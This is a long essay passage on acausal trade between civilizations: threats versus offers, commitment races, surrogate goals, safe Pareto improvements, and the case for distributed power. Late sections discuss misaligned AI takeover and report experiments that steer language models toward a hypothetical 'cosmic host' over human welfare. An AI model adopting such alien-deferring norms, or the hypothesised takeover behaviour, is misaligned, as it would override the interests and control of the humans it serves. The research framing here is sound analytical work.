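Aliens who cared about a ruler's subjects could face the same choice. The ruler might agree to treat some of its subjects well if the aliens guaranteed its control over the others. If the aliens kept such a deal, the subjects left out of it would lose the only outsiders who had been willing to intervene.

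## How threats between civilizations could cancel the gains

A ruler whose subjects matter to outsiders could offer to treat those subjects better in return for payment, or threaten to treat them worse if the outsiders refuse to pay. Both exploit the outsiders' concern for people they can't otherwise help, but only the offer can leave the outsiders better off.

### What separates a threat from an offer

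An offer gives its target a new option and takes nothing away, while a threat leaves its target worse off than if the other party had never existed, whether the target gives in or refuses. If a ruler breaks a deal and a neighbour stops building the ruler's monuments in response, the neighbour has not made a threat, because the ruler is only back where it would have been without the neighbour. If the neighbour instead punishes the ruler by harming something the ruler values, the ruler ends up worse off than it would have been alone.

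A ruler might wish that a peaceful neighbour had never existed just because it occupies galaxies the ruler wanted. A better test for a threat is therefore whether dealing with the neighbour leaves the ruler worse off than never having heard from it. Even then, the two sides may disagree about what counts as normal. If one has always provided some benefit and now demands payment to continue, the other may call that a threat.

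Courts face a similar difficulty. MacAskill notes that the law often punishes threats of violence but lets someone ask for money by saying they will be sad without it, even if this distresses the other person. He suggests that an objective line may be very hard to draw, since existing law still leaves room for threats that destroy value. Civilizations that share no court would also have to agree on who enforces that line.

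### Why concern for others can be exploited

Threats are most effective when carrying them out would hurt the target a lot and the threatener little. An agent that is indifferent to suffering gives up only the resources it uses to cause it, while an agent that wants suffering to end everywhere is worse off wherever it occurs. The caring agent may also be unwilling to retaliate in the same way. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less likely to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

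Military strength does little to prevent this. A ruler that wants only its own monuments can protect them by holding its territory, but an agent with universe-wide values also cares what happens in territory that others control, where its defences cannot reach.

The conditions that allow outside trade also allow extortion. To trade with a ruler, outsiders must know what it wants, be able to affect it, and make promises that the ruler believes. Outsiders who can do this can usually make believable threats too. A ruler that cares about nothing beyond its borders is hard to extort from a distance, but it also has nothing to gain from acausal cooperation.

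The people under the ruler could suffer most. A ruler that is indifferent to them has no reason to mistreat them deliberately unless it learns that outsiders would offer resources to protect them.

### How much damage executed threats could do

An executed threat is harm that someone carries out because the target refused a demand. Suppose a share *s* of all resources goes into executed threats of the worst kind, and everything else goes to the best possible use by the standards of some moral view. If that view gives bads *w* times the weight of goods, the future is worth

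(1 − *s*) − *ws*

where 1 is the best possible future. In MacAskill's example, where *s* is 1 percent, equal weights cost the future one percentage point because those resources do no good and another because they do harm.

After allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is correct, MacAskill himself estimates that bads should get about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. The table applies the formula to these weights and to the equal and hundredfold weights in his example.

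| Weight of bads relative to goods | Value if 1% of resources goes to executed threats | Share of resources that would reduce the value to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 95% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 9% |
| 100 | −1% | just under 1% |

The losses look modest at MacAskill's weights only because the calculation assumes that all other resources do as much good as possible. That assumption fails for values that a sole ruler neglects. Suppose outside trade persuades a ruler to devote 1 percent of its resources to such values, and the rest of its spending is worth nothing by their standards. If bads weigh ten times as much as goods, carrying out threats with only 0.1 percent of the resources would cancel the whole gain.

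Some moral views are even more vulnerable. If there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad, extra happiness eventually can't make up for extra suffering. Other views limit both and count goods and bads separately. Forethought expects a large future society to reach both limits, so if the limit on bads is at least as large as the limit on goods, the total can't be better than zero.

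It is very hard to estimate what share of resources would go to carrying out threats. A threat that succeeds never has to be carried out, and carrying out one that failed usually leaves the threatener worse off, so well-informed parties should seldom do it. It is more likely to happen if the threatener wrongly expects its target to give in, or if the target mistakes a real threat for a bluff.

### Threats without contact

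In principle, an agent could threaten a ruler it will never meet. It would predict how the ruler would respond to a demand and harm something the ruler values if it predicted a refusal. The ruler would have to work out that such an agent exists and what it wants. Like trade based on prediction, such threats seem unlikely for now but perhaps possible between superintelligent civilizations.

ECL gives agents a reason not to make threats. An agent that threatens others should expect similar agents to threaten it, and since threats usually destroy value, these agents would all do better if none of them made threats. But this reasoning does not protect the ruler against agents whose decisions are not correlated with the ruler's.

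MacAskill says only that some decision theories are more vulnerable to threats than others. A causal decision theorist gives in to a neighbour's credible threat if the harm would be worse than meeting the demand, unless giving in would invite further threats. The same theorist ignores a threat from a distant civilization that acts on a prediction of the theorist's choice, because giving in can't change what that civilization does. An evidential decision theorist might give in to the distant civilization too, since refusing would be evidence that it had predicted a refusal and caused the harm.

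If the predictor threatens only agents that it expects to give in, a functional decision theorist adopts a policy of refusing and so is never threatened. An evidential decision theorist could also decide to refuse before learning whether anyone is threatening it, because that decision would be evidence that it faces fewer threats. Once it knows about a threat, refusing no longer provides that evidence.

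### The race to commit first

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that judge every action by its expected consequences and don't care how their options arose. Such an agent makes a threat whenever it expects the target to give in without retaliating. It also gives in to credible threats itself, unless it has enough of a reputation to protect. When two such agents meet, each can therefore gain by committing first. The game of Chicken is an example. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve to avoid a crash.

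If both drivers throw away their steering wheels at the same time, they crash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs separately commit to punishing bullies. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand for more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and go to war. The ruler and partner in the earlier example, who favoured different solutions, would face the same danger if each committed to its favourite before they met.

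Agents can enter this race without being in contact, because the order depends on whether an agent commits before it learns of the other's commitments, not on the date. An agent that studies others first may discover that they have already committed, and then has to adapt to them. All the agents would do better if they learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit while it still knows little. Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining makes this worse, because agents that can follow one another's reasoning can't bluff.

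*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist distant influence by not simulating the other party until it had made its own commitments. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the proposal might stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster. The author seems right to have narrowed the claim. An agent can't respond to demands it knows nothing about, but two agents that commit without simulating each other may still make incompatible demands.

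Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argues that this may not hold for an advanced AI, which could bind itself by changing its own code and might be harder to punish or have less reputation to lose. A sole ruler fits this description well, since it would answer to nobody at home and might meet new neighbours only once in hundreds of millions of years. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious, and much depends on whether agents can make commitments that take account of other agents' commitments.

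### Refusing as a policy

If an agent never gives in, others have little to gain by threatening it. But this policy deters them only if they know about it before they commit to their threats, and even then some may go ahead.

Suppose that a ruler loses 10 units by giving in to a demand and 100 if a threat is carried out. If the ruler always gives in, every potential threatener makes a demand and gets 10. If it always refuses, most make no threat, but a fraction *q* carry out the harm regardless, for an average loss of 100*q* per potential threatener. Refusing is better only if *q* is below 10 percent. For a ruler that considers the harm a hundred times worse, the limit is 0.1 percent. The rulers that care most about preventing harm therefore need to be the most confident that refusing deters threats.

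A policy of refusing all threats may also provoke the harm it is meant to prevent. Tobias Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, warns that threateners might punish agents for adopting such a policy, to discourage others from doing the same. The agent must also be able to recognise threats, and one that is too suspicious could turn down useful trades.

### Giving threateners a harmless target

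Baumann's alternative is a surrogate goal, which an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent originally cared about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann named it in 2017. In his example, an agent that wants to survive also decides to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Someone who would have threatened to kill the agent can threaten to make the sphere instead. If the agent refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the threatener makes a harmless sphere instead of killing the agent.

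For this to work, the agent should respond to the new threat as it would have to the old one. Giving in more readily attracts more extortion, while giving in less readily may lead threateners to return to the original target. The new threat should also require about as many resources from the threatener as the old one. An odd object such as the sphere is useful because it almost never appears by accident, so the agent need not waste resources on preventing it.

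The agent can still lose resources by giving in. It may also struggle to convince anyone that the new goal is real. People often judge an agent's values by its actions, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, and an agent that never spends anything on preventing spheres shows no sign of caring about them. A threatener may know that the original target would be easier to attack. The agent could make the sphere an easier target, but this would weaken its bargaining position.

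If many agents care about the same thing but choose different surrogate goals, a threatener can pressure them all at once only by threatening what they originally shared. This is a serious weakness for a coalition built around a consensus good. The agents could all adopt the same surrogate goal, but if they can't communicate, they would struggle to agree on something so arbitrary.

Some evidence suggests that designers could give AI systems surrogate goals. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models respond to threats to burn money as they would to ordinary threats. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a money-burning threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. Training a model on examples worked much better than simply instructing it to adopt the goal. So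 did using separate prompts to detect the money-burning threat, translate it into an ordinary one and choose a response, and this method had the fewest side effects. These results concern how the threatened agent behaves, and do not show that a threatener would agree to threaten to burn money instead.

Surrogate goals also protect only what their adopter already cared about. A vain ruler could use one to protect its monuments without helping anyone else. If the ruler threatened its own subjects, the outsiders who cared about those subjects would need to adopt a surrogate goal, and the ruler would have to believe that they had.

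### Agreements that make conflict less costly

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who could hold a lottery for territory instead of fighting over it. Each would have the same chance of winning the lottery as it would have had of winning the war.

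Suppose a ruler and its neighbour could fight a war over 200 units. The war would destroy 10, and the ruler would have a 30 percent chance of winning the rest. The ruler could expect 57 units from the war and the neighbour 133. If they held a lottery for all 200 units at the same odds instead, they could expect 60 and 140. They would only have to agree on the odds and on honouring the result, not on a fair division.

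DiGiovanni and colleagues study bargaining between computer programs that can read each other's code. In one of their examples, two AI assistants have to choose a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each insists on its favourite, they don't meet and both get nothing. The programs could agree in advance to switch to the third slot whenever this happens.

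Agreeing to this doesn't weaken either side's position, because 1 is the least each could get from any efficient deal, meaning one where neither side could do better without the other doing worse. The paper proves that, under fairly mild assumptions about what the parties believe, each always does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate up to this minimum. The guarantee would prevent the threatened harm, but it may be worth little to a victim of extortion, whose worst efficient outcome could be handing over everything the threatener demands.

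Distant civilizations may also be unable to read each other's code or verify that it is still running. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) finds that in some settings, even deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists is computationally hard. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) considers such improvements unusually robust, but warns that AIs or people might make incompatible commitments before considering them. If conflict would do them less harm, the parties might also make more aggressive demands. These agreements protect only the parties to them, so a lottery for territory may spare two rulers a war without helping the people who live there.

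### One ruler compared with many actors

When many groups hold power on Earth, each may be able to threaten the others. A sole ruler has no rivals on Earth, so taking power ends those threats.

It is doubtful that having a single ruler would make Earth a less dangerous source of threats to other civilizations. If each of a hundred powerful actors has an independent 1 percent chance of being willing to carry out terrible threats, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is willing. But if they have equal resources, the willing actors control only 1 percent of the total on average. The average is the same under a ruler picked at random, who would control everything and have a 1 percent chance of being willing. The other actors might also join forces against one who made threats, while nobody on Earth could restrain a ruler. And if the struggle for absolute power favours ruthless people,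 the ruler's chance of being willing would be higher than 1 percent.

A ruler could also be an easier target. An extortionist would have to understand only one agent, and a single bad decision could lose everything Earth's civilization owns. When many people own resources, each can surrender only their own share. They may be especially hard to extort through something they all value a little, because each would prefer that somebody else meet the demand. Coordination can remove that protection. Forethought's paper on moral public goods warns that a group that pools its resources for what its members all like may be easier to threaten with something they all dislike. According to the paper, the members probably wouldn't be worse off overall by their own standards, but those who care mostly about preventing bad outcomes might be.

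A ruler might also be harder to extort. It could adopt a consistent policy of refusal, or a single surrogate goal, without having to persuade anyone else. If it were selfish and well defended, outsiders might have nothing to threaten it with.

The ruler's character therefore matters more than the number of actors. An isolated ruler that cares only about itself may be the safest from extortion, but it is also the least likely to serve neglected values. Opening that ruler to outside bargaining would restore the danger of threats but not the independent groups on Earth that might have resisted them.

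## Whether the possibility should change decisions today

If other civilizations might one day bargain with a sole ruler, keeping power distributed could be less urgent, because failure might do less harm. Such trade could also be worth promoting for its own sake, for example by making future rulers or AI systems more willing to cooperate with agents they will never meet. Someone might think this trade is far too unlikely to rely on and still think it is worth encouraging.

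### How much the case for distributed power shrinks

Suppose the future achieves 10 percent of its best possible value if many people share power, and 1 percent if one ruler holds it all. Keeping power distributed is then worth 9 percentage points. Let *q* be the probability that outside trade would raise the ruler's future to the same 10 percent. The benefit of distributed power becomes

10 − [10*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*)] = 9(1 − *q*)

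If *q* is 10 percent, the benefit falls from 9 points to 8.1. These numbers are invented, though 10 percent is close to MacAskill's estimate in *Convergence and Compromise* that the expected value of the future, if civilization survives, is 5 to 10 percent of what it could be.

Such a small discount would rarely change a decision. Keeping power distributed may have drawbacks, such as slower decisions in an emergency, but the prospect of outside trade would change the choice only if those drawbacks amount to between 8.1 and 9 points.

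A much higher *q* is hard to justify. For ECL to help, the ruler must care at least slightly about some consensus good, accept a decision theory that supports ECL, and expect enough correlated agents with other values. The good gained through ECL must also serve the values the ruler neglects, and threats must not cancel the gain. If these five conditions are independent and each has a 50 percent chance, *q* is about 3 percent and the benefit is 8.7 points. At 80 percent each, *q* is about 33 percent and the benefit is still 6 points. The conditions may well be positively correlated, which would raise *q*. Contact with aliens offers another chance of trade, though a very late one.

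The assumption that outside trade helps only under a sole ruler also biases the model in favour of trade. If trade added 5 points to both futures, the benefit of distributed power would stay at 9 points. It could even grow, because people who own resources could bargain with outsiders for their own values instead of hoping that someone else will. And if contact with outsiders led them to threaten a ruler and carry out the threats, the future under that ruler could be worth less than 1 percent.

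### Whether higher stakes reverse the conclusion

This calculation gives a percentage point the same importance whether or not acausal cooperation works. But if our choices are evidence about the choices of countless other agents, far more may depend on what we choose. In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruistic person should therefore usually act on evidential decision theory, even if they think causal decision theory is more likely to be correct.

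The main example is a version of Newcomb's problem. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a reliable predictor expected you to take B alone, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because that saves one more life whatever is in B, and evidential decision theory recommends taking only B.

Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time and you give evidential decision theory a 5 percent chance of being correct. On that theory, taking only B is better by 8.8 lives, which your 5 percent credence reduces to 0.44. On causal decision theory, taking both is better by one life, which your 95 percent credence reduces to 0.95, so you should take both. Now add other agents who face the same problem and always choose as you do. The evidential stakes grow with every agent, while the causal stakes stay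 the same, because you can't affect what the others do. With three agents, including you, the evidential side reaches 1.32 and you should take only B. (The 99 and 5 percent are invented.)

The argument depends on people hedging between decision theories, which MacAskill and colleagues support with two cases. In one, the only reason to take the second box is a stick of gum, while taking a single box is evidence that you will save a million people. In the other, the second box certainly contains a million doses, and taking a single box is evidence only that you will get the gum as well. Intuitively, you should leave the gum in the first case and take both boxes in the second. Neither decision theory gives both answers, but weighing the two theories by what is at stake does.

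They also imagine that you could pay $5 for a book from the future that proves which theory is correct. Refusing seems reckless when lives are at stake, yet under either theory alone, the $5 would be wasted because you could already work out what to do. They acknowledge that this shows only that uncertainty about decision theory matters in some way, not that hedging is the right response. Hedging also requires comparing the two theories' stakes on a common scale, which is harder in an infinite universe.

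One objection is that the argument is fanatical, meaning that it lets a tiny chance of enormous stakes determine the decision. The wager partly avoids this problem because its hedging premise applies only when the credences in the two theories "aren't very different". Someone who gives evidential decision theory a 30 percent chance may have to take the wager seriously, but someone who gives it one chance in a billion can reasonably decline. The right cutoff between these is hard to determine.

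Even if the wager succeeds, it doesn't show that concentrated power is less worrying. Where outside trade makes futures with concentrated and distributed power equally good, keeping power distributed gains nothing, and multiplying the stakes by a huge number doesn't change that. The wager also raises the stakes in worlds where outside trade fails, because people here keeping power distributed is evidence that similar people elsewhere do so too. This holds even if the rulers who would otherwise have emerged would all have rejected ECL.

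The difficulty comes from small differences between the futures. Suppose outside trade works with 10 percent probability, the stakes are then a million times as high, and having a sole ruler still changes the outcome by 0.1 points before that scaling. The expected effect is 10,000 points, far more than the 8.1 from the ordinary case. But nobody knows whether it would be a gain or a loss. A sole ruler might be a better partner because it can commit all of Earth's resources to one policy, or a worse one because ruthless people are more likely to win absolute power. Until there is a good reason to expect one effect to be larger, the better understood reasons for distributing power seem a safer guide.

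### What evidential cooperation would change now

*Implications of ECL* lists the ways Finnveden thinks ECL could matter for decisions today. His advice is for people who care, at least in part, about what happens in places they can't causally affect. He calls his conclusions speculative, and most of the changes he expects are modest.

| What people might do | Finnveden's guess about how ECL changes its value |
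|---|---|
| Influence how a misaligned AI would treat alien civilizations | 1.5 to 10 times as valuable |
| Prevent human extinction from causes other than AI | Probably still at least half as valuable |
| Prevent misaligned AI from taking over | Probably still at least half as valuable |

ECL gives us a reason to care about alien values, which makes preventing extinction somewhat less valuable, because aliens might use the space that humanity left empty. Finnveden earlier estimated that about a third of the space we could claim would otherwise stay empty. He also guesses that the chance of intelligent life not evolving again on Earth may be only one in three. On these estimates, about 10 percent of the space would go unused if humanity went extinct. Someone who went from ignoring alien values to caring about them as much as their own would therefore cut the value they place on preventing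 extinction by at most a factor of ten. Finnveden expects a much smaller effect, because he thinks ECL gives random alien values much less weight than our own.

ECL also gives people with different moral aims a reason to compete less. Suppose two factions want different things but would both benefit from preventing a catastrophe. If a member of one faction works on prevention instead of fighting for influence, that is evidence that members of the other faction do the same on planets where the positions are reversed. Finnveden doubts that this matters much in current contests, such as those between AI companies or between the United States and China, because they are not mainly about universe-wide values.

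He thinks it matters more between people who want to create very good futures and people who want to prevent suffering. They should take good opportunities to help each other, choose work partly by what each is best at, and avoid seriously damaging the other group's aims.

Concern about suffering may also be more common across the universe than any detailed human idea of a good future. Suppose ten times as many agents share someone's view of suffering as share their ideal future, but these agents' decisions correlate with that person's only half as closely on average. Reducing suffering then becomes five times as valuable relative to creating the ideal future. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows whether aliens would recognise suffering as humans understand it.

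### Spreading power and encouraging cooperation together

Finnveden's proposals mostly concern what people should do if they already accept ECL. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, Forethought's paper on consensus goods, tentatively recommends encouraging ECL among those who will control the future. It also recommends distributing power widely, so it does not treat encouraging ECL as a reason to accept a sole ruler.

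This combination makes sense because the two measures can fail for different reasons. Shared power helps even if ECL is a mistake, and if power becomes concentrated anyway, ECL might still help. If shared power had a 50 percent chance of securing enough spending on consensus goods, and ECL had an independent 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 55 percent, compared with 10 percent under a sole ruler.

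Distributing power works much less well if people can't make one another contribute to shared goals. Forethought therefore warns against giving individuals total control of their own resources, and against dividing the future among millions of independent states. It prefers one government, or a few, that can tax people to pay for goods they vote for. Social pressure can also get people to contribute, but probably only in communities of hundreds or thousands. Forethought also supports research into voluntary funding methods, particularly ones with several rounds in which people can see who has already paid.

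Both kinds of cooperation could also fund popular goods that do harm, so what people like may matter more than how generous they are. For example, Forethought mentions that many people might want to punish wrongdoers excessively, which could do harm. Universal coordination could also turn vast areas of space into nature preserves that the authors consider worthless, when private consumption would have done a little good. They don't expect such cases to dominate, since most people's values aren't directly opposed.

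They are somewhat more hopeful about ECL than about cooperation on Earth, because a good that appeals to many kinds of minds is less likely to reflect human prejudice. But civilizations that practise ECL might mostly agree on goals that are merely useful, such as survival and growth. This seems a good reason to study what agents would promote together before encouraging them to promote more of it.

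### Why not try to become the ruler

Someone who expects few others to share their moral views might conclude that they should seek power themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against this in *Convergence and Compromise*. They think people should act mainly as if broad moral convergence were true of aliens and AIs as well as humans.

They compare what one person could achieve with and without convergence. Suppose there is almost no convergence, a person holds a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on course to be one hundred-millionth as good as it would be if that person controlled everything. Multiplying that person's power by a hundred would make the future one millionth as good, a gain of about one part in a million.

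Suppose convergence is broad, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and a surviving civilization would achieve 10 percent of the best possible value. Raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 also gains about one part in a million. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a person who devoted their life to the problem could probably do better than that. MacAskill adds that he would care more about the far future if convergence were true, because he would then be more likely to have strong preferences about events on a cosmic scale.

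The argument is fairly convincing for ordinary people but much weaker for anyone close to absolute power, because a person with a realistic chance of taking control could multiply their power by far more than a hundred. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise this exception and mention that there may be other arguments against seeking power. One is that people who seek absolute power may be wrong about which values are correct, and if they succeeded, nobody could stop them.

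Acting as if convergence were true does not make a sole ruler safe, because the case for convergence depends on good conditions, and early irreversible decisions could prevent them.

### Shaping the attitudes of future AI systems

A future dictator is hard to influence because nobody can identify them yet. Developers can influence AI systems more directly, since they choose how to train them. If an AI might become the sole ruler or advise one, the traits that would matter most for ECL are how it makes decisions and whether it cares about places it can't affect causally.

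Finnveden suggests that a misaligned AI sympathetic to ECL might give humanity a "solar-system-sized utopia" instead of killing everyone. This would require distant agents to value the survival of young civilizations more than other uses of the same resources. Such an AI might also avoid conflict with alien civilizations. But it is very difficult to tell which changes to a misaligned AI would do more good than harm, and Finnveden doesn't claim to know. Making an AI care about distant places, for example, would give others more ways to threaten it.

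Some early tests examined how current language models respond to such ideas. In *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi* (2026), the author used constitutions, documents of principles for an AI to follow, to steer models towards the norms of Bostrom's cosmic host. Six AI delegates with different ethical outlooks proposed changes to a 37-clause document modelled on an early constitution from Anthropic. The project then combined these changes into two versions, one giving the cosmic host a 10 percent chance of existing and the other 90 percent. The project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, instead describes the percentage as the voting weight of the delegate who represented the host. The difference matters because someone may be sure that the host exists and still not want to obey it.

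The author then gave each model 30 scenarios, with and without a constitution in its prompt. Language models had written the scenarios, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each one, the model chose whether to protect human welfare, reduce suffering or follow the host's norms. The author ran most tests three times.

Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's norms 18 percent of the time, compared with 3 to 7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus models and no more than 11 percent for OpenAI's GPT models. The 90 percent constitution raised Gemini's figure to 35 percent, while the 10 percent version lowered it by 15 points. Claude Opus 4.6 moved only 3 points towards the host, and GPT-5.1 moved away from it. Opus 4.5 became much less likely to put human welfare first, but mostly chose to reduce suffering instead.

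Another constitution left out aliens and simulations and kept only abstract reasoning about which policies many similar agents should adopt. It moved some models further than the 90 percent constitution did.

| Model | Change in choices for the host's norms, 90 percent constitution | Change with abstract reasoning only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 points | +25 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 points | +26 points |
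| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | +7 points | +20 points |

The author takes this as a sign that Gemini responds to the decision theory and not just to talk of aliens. Gemini 3 Pro also moved 29 points towards evidential decision theory on separate questions about problems like Newcomb's, compared with 12 for Opus 4.5 and 6 for GPT-5.1. OLMo moved towards causal decision theory on those questions, so its results in the table may not reflect an understanding of the argument.

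Another possible explanation for the table is that the abstract document also left out the 90 percent constitution's rule ranking the prevention of severe suffering above other goals. That rule clearly affected some answers. In one scenario, following the host's norms meant letting trillions of simulated agents suffer, and several models that had favoured the host without a constitution switched to preventing suffering when given one. To help show whether the decision theory matters, the author suggests testing a document of the same length and structure whose reasoning makes no sense.

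The evidence has other weaknesses. Thirty scenarios run three times give 90 answers, so the 3-point change in Opus 4.6 amounts to about three answers. The models only read the constitutions in their prompts, which may have much less effect than training. The results can also change from one model version to the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the host's norms less often than its predecessor and human welfare more often. *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi* is therefore a poor guide to what an AI with real power would do, but it suggests that developers may already be unintentionally changing how their models respond to these ideas.

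### Waiting before commitments that nobody can undo

These questions can wait unless someone is about to make a decision that later people can't reverse. Examples include fixing an AI's values permanently, sending out probes that will never accept new instructions, and binding a civilization to one bargaining policy. Finnveden would leave most decisions about ECL to a wiser future civilization and looks mainly for mistakes that could prevent that civilization from deciding well.

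A civilization that expects to last billions of years would lose very little reachable space by waiting. On the estimate that Matolcsi derived from Ord's work, each year of delay loses about one five-billionth of the reachable resources, so a thousand years of reflection would lose about 0.00002 percent. The risk of destruction in the meantime could matter far more. If civilization faced a one in a million chance of destruction each year, a thousand years of waiting would lose about 0.1 percent of the future's expected value, or 5,000 times as much. This favours fixing urgent dangers quickly while leaving open how to use distant galaxies. A civilization could even begin to settle space during that time, as long as its settlers could still change their plans.

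ECL itself may give people a reason to delay commitments. Someone who treats their own choice as evidence about others' choices should be reluctant to enter a commitment race, so Finnveden thinks spreading knowledge of ECL might discourage premature commitments. But people who think carelessly about ECL could also start such a race.

Knowing more is not always safer, because a civilization that learns too early what others do can lose its influence over them. Finnveden suggests that it may be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and we are more competent. This conflicts somewhat with Forethought's advice to encourage ECL, although people could study the theory now without training AI systems to act on it. Studying it first seems better, because people can abandon a mistaken theory much more easily than a powerful AI that has already committed to it can.

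A pause also needs protection from whoever would gain by ending it. A sole ruler can end the pause at any time, but if many groups hold power, each has a reason to stop the others from making an irreversible choice alone.
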